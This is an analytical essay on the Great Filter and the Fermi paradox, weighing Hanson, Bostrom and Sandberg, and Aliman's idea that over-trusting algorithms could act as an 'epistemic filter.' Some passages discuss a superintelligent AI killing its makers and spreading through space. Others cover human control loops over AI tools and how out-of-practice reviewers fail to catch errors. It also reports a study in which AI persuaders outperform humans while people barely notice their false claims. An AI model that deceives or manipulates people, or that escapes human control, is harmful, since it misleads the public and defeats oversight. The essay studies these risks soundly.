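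A Lean proof establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to check whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and whether the result is new and interesting. Mathematicians will need a long time to judge a release of this size.

Even if the result met every criterion, it wouldn't contradict Aliman's central claim. She could classify it as dark matter mining, because a theorem that follows from accepted axioms fits what people already knew. But formal proofs do count against her view that programs must give up reliability for speed when they search for new results within a framework. When a program can check proofs mechanically, it can generate candidates quickly and keep only those that pass. This method doesn't work for a new theory of physics, because there is no complete set of axioms to check it against.

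A laboratory discovery could be harder to credit to an AI system. If biologists gave the system their unpublished findings and it then helped them identify a new enzyme, the discovery would be poor evidence of what the system could do alone. Even if the system deserved all the credit, the discovery would not meet Aliman's criterion, because a new enzyme is not a new theory of the universe.

Joint work of this kind exposes a weakness in that criterion. Aliman writes that paradigm-changing ideas can come only from people, and that a program may help to write them up, so she can credit the people with the decisive idea whenever the two work together. A fairer test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1900 and see whether it arrives at something like relativity from the evidence then available. Physicists could judge the result without knowing why the model worked. A failure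 would show only that this model couldn't do it. A success would be strong evidence against the claim that tunneling is non-algorithmic, though it would not meet Aliman's own conditions.

Even if Aliman is right that only people can create paradigm-changing explanations, that wouldn't make them better at measuring existential risk. She says that people can't know the timing of such breakthroughs in advance either, so a human forecaster would have no more idea than a program of which dangers and remedies the next century will bring. Her claim would matter for responding to such risks, because a civilisation threatened by a new danger would need people who could still invent the remedy.

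## The Great Filter and what it can measure

Humanity has no past existential catastrophes to count, but older civilisations may already have faced the dangers ahead of us. Astronomers have found no sign of such civilisations. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that this absence is evidence about our own chances. The absence limits how often dead matter turns into a civilisation that spreads through space, but the limit applies to the whole path, so we can't infer from it how dangerous the part ahead of us is.

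### An empty sky

Hanson expects any life that can spread to do so, because a few members of a species are enough to fill a new niche even if the others would rather stay at home. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, imagines robot probes that land on a planet or an asteroid, mine it and build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth they might need twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so any inhabitants would have had plenty of time.

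Hanson also expects that we would notice. Settlers would surround stars with solar collectors or take planets apart for materials, yet ordinary physics explains the appearance of our solar system, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well. He concluded that nobody close enough to have reached us by now has ever begun such an expansion, and he listed the steps that lead to one:

1. a suitable star system
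2. molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonisation

The list is not meant to be complete. Researchers have plausible accounts of how each step could happen without extraordinary luck, but if all those accounts were right, another civilization should have reached Earth long ago. None has, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks.

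### What the silence limits

Let *P* be the chance that a suitable place eventually produces an expanding civilisation. It is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the earlier ones went well. If there are *M* such places, the chance that none of them succeeds is

$$(1-P)^M\approx e^{-MP}$$

Hanson puts the number of stars in the visible universe at about $10^{22}$. If one in a hundred is suitable, *M* is $10^{20}$. The chance of an empty sky is then 37% if *P* is $10^{-20}$, but only about 0.005% if *P* is $10^{-19}$. So *P* is probably not much more than $10^{-20}$. It could be far less, because lower values are also consistent with an empty sky.

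To learn about our future, we have to split *P* into the chance of reaching our stage and the chance of getting from there to expansion.

| Chance of reaching our stage | Expected civilisations at our stage | Highest chance of getting through that fits the silence |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{12}$ | about 1 in a trillion |
| $10^{-18}$ | 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 1 | no useful limit |
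| $10^{-30}$ | almost certainly none but us | no limit |

The second row matches an example of Hanson's, in which life had to pass nine hard biological steps, each with a chance of about one in a hundred. The chance of passing all nine is about 10⁻¹⁸, so a total of 10⁻²⁰ leaves humanity with about a 1% chance of not destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. Hanson offered this as one possible explanation of the silence, and noted that the filter need not be spread evenly over the steps.

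Astronomers would see the same empty sky in every case in the table, so we need independent evidence about the past steps to determine which case is ours. Most of that evidence has to come from biology.

### How hard the past steps were

Life on Earth passing the first seven steps doesn't show that they were easy. As Bostrom points out, everyone who asks how easy they were lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether that happens on most suitable planets or on one in a million billion. This is a selection effect, like the one behind the anthropic shadow.

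The speed of evolution is also a poor guide to how hard its steps were. Hanson compares it to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where someone opens all five in time, the last two locks take about 14 minutes each on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Similarly, life may have appeared fairly early on Earth even if its origin was extremely unlikely, because on planets where it took much longer, no observers would have evolved in time.

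Bostrom looks for steps that took a very long time and happened only once. Cells with a nucleus are a good candidate, since they appeared some 1.8 billion years after simpler cells and, as far as anyone knows, only once. Flight and sight are poor candidates because they evolved several times. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language. A long delay and a single occurrence can suggest that a step was hard, but Hanson's locks show why we can't tell from a long delay whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

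Some researchers doubt that the past steps were so improbable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues against the model and treats the Great Filter as depending on it. But the silence would still need explaining if the past steps were easy. We would then be closer to the top of the table, unless civilisations don't expand or we can't see them when they do.

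### Why Bostrom hoped for a dead Mars

Bostrom wrote that "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars would lift his spirit. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, and its origin could not be the main obstacle. More of the filter would then have to lie in later steps, including those ahead of us. Finding bacteria on Mars would be bad news, and finding a vertebrate fossil would be much worse, because the fossil would show that life can also get through nearly all the steps before intelligence.

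Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that most of the filter is the origin of life, 25% that it is a later step in our past, and 25% that it lies ahead. Finding life that began independently on Mars would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter lies ahead to 50%. If the chance of finding life there were only 10% even when life starts easily, finding none would lower the chance of a filter ahead only from 25% to about 24%.

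We would learn little about how easily life begins from finding life on Mars if microbes had travelled between the two planets, because that life would not be independent of ours. Hanson discussed this after researchers reported in 1996 possible traces of ancient life in a Martian meteorite. He also thought that a radio signal from another civilisation would probably be bad news, and worse the nearer its source, because it would suggest that many others reach our stage and fail to go further.

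### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between an empty sky and the expectation that so many stars should have produced somebody. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the expectation comes from treating rough guesses as if they were certain. People usually reach it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

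$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets around each star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. $L$ is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

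Sandberg and colleagues explain the mistake with a toy model in which the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be $3.7\times10^{-44}$.

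But nobody in this example knows that the factors are all 0.1. If each were 0.05, the expected number of civilisations would be 0.2, and the galaxy would be empty 82% of the time. Sandberg and colleagues used a computer to repeatedly draw the nine factors at random, and 21.45% of the resulting galaxies were empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pushes it up. In half of the draws, the expected number is below about nine.

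They then did the same with the real equation in two ways. First, they drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. The average of *N* was 53 million, but there was a 30% chance that *N* was below one, which they treat as meaning that we are alone in the Galaxy. Second, they used their own judgment of how uncertain each factor is. The rate at which life begins was by far the most uncertain, and they gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average of *N* was then 27 million, but the chance that we are alone rose to 52% for the Galaxy and was 38% for the observable universe.

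These chances do not yet account for our failure to find other civilizations. Including that evidence raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars add only a few points, because those stars are a tiny share of the hundreds of billions in the Galaxy. The absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy adds much more.

### Whether the silence is a warning

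Hanson thought that we should fear for our future if we can't find the filter in our past. Sandberg and colleagues think the lack of any sign of other civilisations gives us very little reason for that fear. It mostly lowers the estimates that were most uncertain to begin with. In their model, it lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of 7 to $10^{37}$, but the median lifetime of civilisations by at most a factor of two.

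Suppose that a civilisation at our stage has either a one in two or a one in a thousand chance of getting through the filter, and that we consider these odds equally likely. Suppose also that there is an even chance that about 100 other civilisations have reached our stage, and otherwise none has. Since we see no signs of others, we can practically rule out the combination of 100 others and the better odds, so the probability of the worse odds rises from 50% to 66%. The rise is smaller if we think it less likely that others reached our stage. If the chance that the 100 others existed is only 10%, the probability of the worse odds rises to just 52%.

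The conclusion depends on Sandberg and colleagues' assumptions. They assumed that at least 1% of intelligent species become detectable, which leaves little room for a strong filter at that step. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past steps covered less than seven orders of magnitude. Someone who is confident that life starts easily should therefore find the silence more worrying than Sandberg and colleagues do. But nobody has explained the origin of life well enough to justify that confidence, so their default guess that the improbable step is behind us seems reasonable.

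Hanson also thought most of the filter was probably biological. He differs from them mainly in how much weight he gives to the possibility that it isn't.

### AI as a candidate

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that one technology, AI, stops nearly all civilisations. He expects machines to surpass human intelligence within decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. Until such a settlement exists, a single disaster could end the civilisation. Armies might hand decisions to AI systems that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligent system might kill its makers with an engineered virus.

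Garrett infers that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. He multiplies all the factors of the Drake equation except *L*, using optimistic values for the biological ones, and gets

$$N\approx 0.01\,L$$

This gives one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at any time, few enough to explain why radio searches have found nothing.

The calculation shows that a short lifetime is consistent with the silence, but it is not evidence that civilisations are short-lived. Garrett sets the biological factors at 0.1 in total and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the total were one in a million, civilisations could last ten million years and *N* would still be one.

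Garrett's optimistic values also require AI to destroy nearly every civilisation that develops it. They imply that a new civilisation appears somewhere in the Galaxy every hundred years, or 50 million in five billion years. If one in a thousand survived its encounter with AI, there would have been 50,000 survivors, any of which might have spread across the Galaxy. Garrett gives reasons to think that AI is dangerous and will be difficult to regulate, but he doesn't show that all 50 million civilisations would fail.

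The best-known objection is that an AI capable of destroying its makers could probably expand into space by itself. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) takes the point from a remark by Hanson that such a disaster "should be visible". If hostile AI had replaced many civilisations, we should see signs of it in the sky, or it should have reached Earth and prevented us from evolving. Garrett himself writes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel. The objection is a serious problem for the scenario in which a superintelligence outlives its makers, unless such systems nearly always stay where they were built or break down. It doesn't affect his scenario of a nuclear war, which destroys the machines too.

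Commenters on the forum version of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* replied that we might not see an AI coming if it expanded at almost the speed of light. If it started 100,000 light years away and travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its expansion. At half the speed of light, we would have 100,000 years of warning. *Once we can see them, it's too late* reports Hanson's similar suggestion that a civilisation serious about spreading would approach the limits set by physics.

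This explains why we don't see an expansion approaching, but not why none has reached us. If such expansions were common, most planets would have lost their chance to develop life like ours long ago, and we would be an odd exception. Another commenter similarly observed that most civilisations that see an empty sky should then live much earlier in the universe's history than we do.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that AI makes the lack of evidence for alien civilizations harder to explain. Once machines can run mines and factories in space, a civilization can reach other stars without sending living settlers. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth could gather within hours. Ivliev therefore places the filter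 before this stage of development.

However, Ivliev also predicts a quiet expansion, with small probes instead of rebuilt galaxies. That weakens the evidence he relies on. Hanson could cite the undisturbed planets and stars as evidence because he expected settlers to change them, but nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly enough to rule out a few small machines.

### What a hazard must do to be a filter

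A danger that destroys one civilisation in ten would be among the worst humanity has faced, but it would explain almost none of the silence, because it accounts for less than 0.05 of the 20 in the exponent. Sandberg and colleagues note that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. Bostrom thinks asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for the Great Filter because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He thinks a more plausible candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and whose discovery nearly always leads to disaster.

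The failure also has to last. A collapse that delays a civilisation by a few thousand years makes no difference if that civilisation had a billion-year head start on us. Bostrom remarks that a species could fail a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

Many proposed filters fail because a civilisation could still get past them. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the filter is depopulation. But if 1% of a population of 8 billion kept growing by 1% a year, it would number 8 billion again in about 460 years. Depopulation could be a filter only if no such group remained anywhere. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. That might explain why none expands quickly, but it doesn't rule out slow expansion. The paper estimates that a civilisation could spread through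 the Galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, so one that took ten times as long would still need at most a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

Several weaker dangers could together stop almost all civilisations, even if none could do so alone. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that there may be no single filter, only poor odds of surviving in a generally dangerous universe. If twenty independent dangers each stopped half of all civilisations, about one in a million would survive them all. The dangers would have to strike before a civilisation spread to many stars, because after that a local disaster would no longer end it.

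Civilisations might also survive and hide. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes this as the only plausible alternative to civilisations having been very rare. If they do hide, the silence puts no limit on their chances of survival. But hiding would have to be nearly universal too. Hanson points out that one dissenting group with the energy of a single star might send a signal we could detect from across the universe.

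A filter is anything that keeps nearly all civilisations from visibly expanding by any route. This is not the same as an existential catastrophe.

| What happens to a civilisation | Is it an existential catastrophe? | Could it explain the silence if it happened nearly everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| A war kills everyone before anyone has left the planet | yes | yes |
| An AI kills its makers and spreads through the Galaxy | yes, unless the AI is a worthy successor | no |
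| People live well on their home planet and never leave | depends on one's values | yes |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers after 10,000 years | no, if the recovery is complete | no |

Even an exact figure for the filter ahead would therefore not give the probability of an existential catastrophe. A contented civilisation that never colonised space would count as a failure, while a murderous AI that did would count as a success. The figure would also be an average over all civilisations at our stage, and humanity's chances could be better or worse. Some dangers, such as asteroids, can kill us even though they fail every test for being a filter.

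## The epistemic existential filter

Most proposed filters are physical events, such as a war or a machine that kills its makers. Aliman suggests that a civilisation could also fail because it stops working things out for itself. In her π-Doom scenario, people come to believe that algorithms think better than they do, hand over their judgement, and later face a danger that nobody understands. She asks whether this will act as an "epistemic existential filter" for humanity. The mechanism is plausible in outline, but a civilisation could fail in the same way by underrating algorithms, and there is little reason to think that either mistake would stop nearly every civilisation.

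### How π-Doom would unfold

Aliman never sets out the scenario as a sequence, but *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era* and *Acentric Intelligence* contain the parts of one:

1. Companies claim that algorithms are superintelligent or soon will be, and much of the public believes them.
2. People come to think less of their own ability to create explanations.
3. They hand over their judgement, even in work where mistakes can kill.
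4. The algorithms make errors, and nobody is in a position to correct them.
5. A danger appears that people could have met with a new idea, and nobody has the idea.

She describes the result as "cognitive resignation" and "running around in (epistemic) circles". She doesn't explain the name, which probably plays on circles and on "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps depend on speed. Aliman worries about programs that are much faster than people and only slightly less reliable. Suppose a person takes ten minutes over a decision and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, while a program takes a tenth of a second and gets 2 in 1,000 wrong. The person makes 48 decisions in an eight-hour day and about one mistake a month. The program makes 864,000 decisions in 24 hours, including 1,728 mistakes. Checking all those decisions at ten minutes each would take 18,000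 people working full time, so the errors would arrive far faster than anyone could find them.

The fifth step relies on her claim that only people can create fundamentally new theories. If programs can too, one of them might supply the missing idea. Even then, the danger would not disappear, because a program that can invent some remedies may still fail to detect the one problem that matters.

Aliman also lists harms that could occur without the whole sequence. False claims of superintelligence could inflame international conflicts or cause a panic with economic consequences. People planning cyberattacks with ordinary programs could go unnoticed while everyone else, including governments that haven't given up thinking, watches for a superintelligence.

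She says the scenario is reversible for now, "but not indefinitely so", and is only one of many possible filters. She also calls it "wholly contingent on a choice of focus", so people can avoid it by paying attention to their own abilities. She does not say how anyone could tell that the point of no return was near. The word "choice" also makes the problem sound easier than it may be. A hospital whose staff all prefer slow human diagnosis could still lose its patients to a faster rival.

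In *Acentric Intelligence*, Aliman describes the present filter more narrowly. Humanity's task "could be to understand" that no civilisation can reliably build something superintelligent relative to itself. Passing the filter would then mean accepting this postulate of hers. The broader idea that a civilisation can lose the ability to correct its mistakes doesn't depend on the postulate.

### Keeping a person in control

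Aliman does not want people to give up algorithms, and thinks humanity may "drastically underestimate" what it could achieve with them. She proposes enclosing each tool used in safety-critical work in a small unit with at least one person, who is slower than the program but more reliable and controls its output. She calls this arrangement a "cyborgnetic control loop". In *Bending Deepfake Geometry?*, the paper that closes the π-Doom project, she adds that a much more advanced civilisation would use algorithmic tools only in such units, and only when necessary and useful.

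How much the person helps depends on how they compare with the program. Suppose the program gets a fraction *p* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a fraction *c* of those errors, but also spoils a fraction *f* of the correct decisions. Together they get this fraction wrong:

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)f$$

The table compares two reviewers who each overturn 1% of the program's correct decisions. The reviewer who is in practice catches 90% of the program's errors, while the one who has relied on the program for years catches 30%.

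| Program's error rate alone | With a practised reviewer | With a reviewer out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45% | 4.45% |
| 2% | 1.18% | 2.38% |
| 0.5% | 1.05% | 1.35% |

The practised reviewer improves the results of any program that errs more than about 1.1% of the time, but the out-of-practice reviewer helps only if the program errs more than about 3.2% of the time, and makes the results worse if it errs less. Human review is therefore vulnerable to the problem it is meant to solve, because people who have stopped exercising their judgement are poor supervisors. The units would need people who regularly do the work without the program.

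The table also shows that a very good program can work better without a reviewer who interferes in routine decisions. A person might still be worth having if they intervene only in rare disasters that the program can't recognise. Where the program makes 864,000 decisions a day, the unit has to slow it down or check a sample. Checking a 1% sample would occupy 180 people and cover about 17 of the 1,728 errors. That might be enough to expose a systematic fault, but nearly all the individual errors would get through.

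### What no existential risk can delete

Just before the final question of *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, Aliman writes that her project encodes "generic conscious invariance" and the idea that "no algorithmic, necessarily relative 'existential risk'" can "reliably delete its existence". The word "delete" shows that her claim is about whether such a risk can reliably destroy something. She isn't saying here whether algorithms can measure existential risk or whether anyone can estimate how likely it is.

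"Its" most likely refers to the conscious invariance, but grammatically it could also refer to the art project. Aliman explains a closely related idea, "cyborgnetic invariance", in *Acentric Intelligence*. She holds that intelligence is relative, so a being is superintelligent only compared with another being. The one exception is a maximum level, α, which every observer would agree is superintelligent. This level belongs to no particular observer and can never exist fully in matter. In the sequel, Aliman calls α non-algorithmic and connects it with a timeless law underlying the universe.

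If α never fully exists in matter, destroying matter can't remove it. An asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would no more affect it than change the fact that seven is a prime number. The sentence may well be true on her theory, but it doesn't protect any living person. She doesn't spell out the connection, but her theory also suggests that a danger is "relative" because it threatens a particular civilisation at a particular level of knowledge, whereas α is the same for everybody.

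### Aliman's objections to probabilities and automated tests

Some of her other claims do concern measurement. In the abstract of *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, Aliman objects to "probabilistic predictions of timelines" because they can easily evade scrutiny and algorithms may have produced them. She prefers bold explanatory theories that people can criticise. In *The Deepfake Universe Apocalypse?*, Aliman and Kester give the example of someone who sets the probability of doom at 100% today and keeps it there for ever, because no number of failures to build a superintelligent algorithm will persuade them that building one is impossible. They compare this to the behaviour of doomsday cults.

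That is a good objection to a prediction without a date, or to a person who refuses to learn from failure. It doesn't apply to a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that superintelligent algorithms are possible and, if they are, an 80% chance in any decade that somebody will build one. After ten years without one, the 90% should fall to 64%, and after twenty years to 26%. Only a person who began at exactly 100% would never have to lower the estimate. It also doesn't matter much whether an algorithm produced a forecast, since anyone can compare the forecast with what happens.

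Aliman also rejects automated evaluation, so human volunteers have to judge the results in her proposed test for superintelligence. She does not extend this rule to existential risk. A program can calculate an asteroid's orbit or count survivors without recognising a new theory of the universe. This is an objection to extending the rule on the grounds that nobody can judge humanity's prospects without understanding new ideas. The rule might support letting people decide which futures count as catastrophes, but Greaves's definition already allows this because people supply the value function.

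### Conditions for an epistemic filter

Aliman doesn't define an epistemic existential filter. The following conditions are a reconstruction, based on how she uses the term and on what a filter has to do:

1. It disables error correction, so that a civilisation can no longer find and fix its important mistakes.
2. As a result, the civilisation dies out or stops developing.
3. The condition is hard to reverse once it has set in.
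4. It recurs, so that nearly every civilisation that reaches this stage fails in this way.

An epistemic failure that meets the first three conditions could be an existential catastrophe for one civilisation. It must also meet the fourth before it could help explain why we have not detected other civilisations.

Suppose a government uses a program to score dangers from 0 to 100 and pays for defences against anything that scores above 50. The program gives a new engineered virus a score of 4 because nothing in its data resembles the virus. This mistake is dangerous, but it isn't yet an epistemic filter, because virologists could notice it and get the government to overrule the program. If they have a 20% chance of doing so each year, the mistake has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. But if the government has closed their laboratories because the program is cheaper, and the chance of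 correction has fallen to 1% a year, the mistake has a 90% chance of lasting that long.

In a different society, a sound program gives the same virus a score of 95. Officials ignore it because they believe no machine can understand a disease, and the virus kills just as many people. Whether this society has lost the ability to correct its errors depends on what would change the officials' minds. If they compare the program's past warnings with what happened, they will find it is usually right. If they hold on principle that no record of success could count as evidence, they too have lost that ability.

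| Condition | The society that trusts a faulty program | The society that ignores a sound program |
|---|---|---|
| Disables error correction | Yes, once nobody can check the program and overrule it | Yes, if officials refuse to look at its record |
| Blocks survival or development | Yes, if the virus is deadly enough | Yes, if the virus is deadly enough |
| Hard to reverse | Yes, if the experts have gone | Less so, because the experts and the program are still there |
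| Recurs across civilisations | Unknown | Unknown |

The difference in the third row gives some support to Aliman's emphasis. Officials who have ignored a good program can stop ignoring it tomorrow, whereas a country that has closed its laboratories may need a generation to train new virologists. But the two mistakes differ only in how long they take to correct, and neither can be corrected once the virus has killed everyone.

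Neither example is evidence about other civilisations, and the fourth condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a planet has 1,000 communities and each has a 99% chance of giving up its own judgement. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is about 0.004%, and a single community that keeps its own judgement might help the others to recover. If they all depend on the same few programs and copy one another, the chance could be close to 99%. An epistemic filter is therefore much more plausible in a world where everyone relies on the same systems.

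To explain why we see no other civilisations, an epistemic filter would also have to take effect before a civilisation built machines that could mine asteroids and travel between stars. With such machines, it might go on expanding for a very long time without anyone having another new idea, and we could still see it from Earth.

### Epistemic security, the vulnerable world and accumulated damage

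Other researchers have described related dangers without relying on Aliman's theory of intelligence. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. In workshops, they worked through hypothetical crises to see how a society might fail to respond in time. The threats they identified include competition for attention, closed communities that reject unwelcome information, and technologies that make it harder to judge a source. A later project by the think tank Demos uses the term to mean a society's collective ability to produce and share trustworthy information.

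*The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the researchers behind the 2020 report, warns that a society might know how to save the world and still fail because its people can't agree on what is true. π-Doom instead concerns a remedy that nobody ever discovers. A society could have excellent epistemic security, with every document authenticated and every rumour quickly corrected, and still leave all its research to programs that never question their assumptions. Conversely, propaganda can ruin a society's response to a pandemic even if nobody in it thinks highly of algorithms.

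Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis puts the danger in technology. As quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, it holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, there is little capacity for preventive policing or global governance. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Everyone there could understand the danger perfectly and still be unable to stop the few people who would use the weapons. His threshold for devastation is lower than existential catastrophe, since it is met if 15% of the world's population dies or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

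The two ideas could call for opposite responses. Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world would take much more preventive policing. In practice, this might mean algorithms that watch everyone and flag suspects faster than any official could review them, the kind of arrangement Aliman warns about.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) comes closest to π-Doom. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. It illustrates the accumulative type with a story set in 2040, in which each problem makes the others harder to manage. Fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, people can't tell whether a message really comes from a friend, criminals use household devices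 to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Damaged knowledge is only one part of Kasirzadeh's account, and the other parts don't require anyone to overrate AI. Automation, for example, can destroy jobs because the programs work well. π-Doom has a single cause, which is what people believe about algorithms, and it could end in long stagnation without any collapse. Kasirzadeh's account has a practical advantage because researchers can observe many of its parts separately, such as attacks on power grids and job losses.

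### Whether people notice false claims

If people can't tell when an AI is wrong, they can't correct it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers measured the effect against a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

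| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in percentage points | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

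The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of claims that were false and people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 would mean no detection and 1 perfect detection.

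This supports part of the π-Doom sequence. A person can accept an AI's errors without having exaggerated beliefs about algorithms, because the claims arrive too fast to examine. The same could happen to the person in one of Aliman's control units if the program produces arguments for its own decisions. The experiment with a slowed-down AI suggests that limiting how much a program can send its supervisor, and how quickly, would be a partial defence. Such a limit would also cut off accurate information, and some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

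The results also give reasons to doubt that the loss of judgement lasts. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage, though people who talk to an AI every day might not have time to return to their earlier views. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and people outside the study may be less willing to talk for that long.

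None of these experiments tested whether people lose skills by relying on AI. The coaching came closest. In it, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but did not become significantly more or less persuasive. However, they were studying the AI and still had to argue for themselves.

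To test for loss of skill, researchers could randomly assign some people to work with a program for several months and others to work without it, then give both groups the same task unaided. To test for misplaced trust, they could plant errors in the program's advice and record how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Both rates matter. If people accept 40% of the bad advice and reject 30% of the good, telling them to trust the program less will reduce the first error but increase the second.

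### Fake photographs and deepfakes

Aliman places π-Doom in what she calls the deepfake era, named for the realistic fake recordings people can now make with AI. Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, explains why such fakes might damage knowledge in general. We can trust what people tell us partly because a recording might expose a lie. If nobody believes recordings any more, liars have less to fear, and ordinary testimony becomes less reliable too.

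Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that people who predict collapse misunderstand why we trust recordings. Cameras have never guaranteed the truth. We trust recordings because photographers, editors and publishers follow rules and face consequences if they break them. Some people were already breaking those rules before deepfakes, by cutting videos misleadingly or showing them out of context. On this view, deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, but not worthless.

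He supports this with the history of photography. In 1869, after a scandal over photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold staged montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, with dates and the names of the people shown, and a historian in the 1930s still took them for photographs of real, though staged, events. During the Spanish-American War, film-makers faked naval battles with toy boats. Newspapers routinely altered their pictures until reporters and photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult. People dealt with the problem as much by changing their habits as by inventing better technology.

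Habgood-Coote also pointed out that many deepfakes were unconvincing, such as a 2022 video in which President Zelensky's head didn't sit properly on his neck. That observation is four years old and is no guide to newer tools. His historical argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the quality of the fakes. It shows that a society can lose confidence in a source of knowledge and then rebuild it, which counts against the third condition for a filter. But newspapers took decades to establish their rules, and a society might need to agree on the facts of a pandemic within weeks.

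The argument also doesn't cover much of π-Doom. Rules against faking help people decide whether a video is genuine, but they don't stop a government from closing its laboratories because it trusts a program.

### The danger of underrating algorithms

The main objection to Aliman, illustrated by the society that ignored a sound program, is that people can also die because they trusted an algorithm too little, yet she treats only excessive trust as a filter. People do underrate algorithms, as experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament did when they underestimated AI progress.

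Aliman's partial answer is that both errors occur. She writes that people who expect imminent superintelligence overrate what programs can do, and that their opponents systematically underrate programs' ability to find and generate new information. In *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, she adds that exaggerated claims often provoke the opposite exaggeration. If so, more honest advertising would reduce both errors. But people can underrate a program for many other reasons, including professional pride, an early version that worked badly, or a philosophical theory about what machines can never do.

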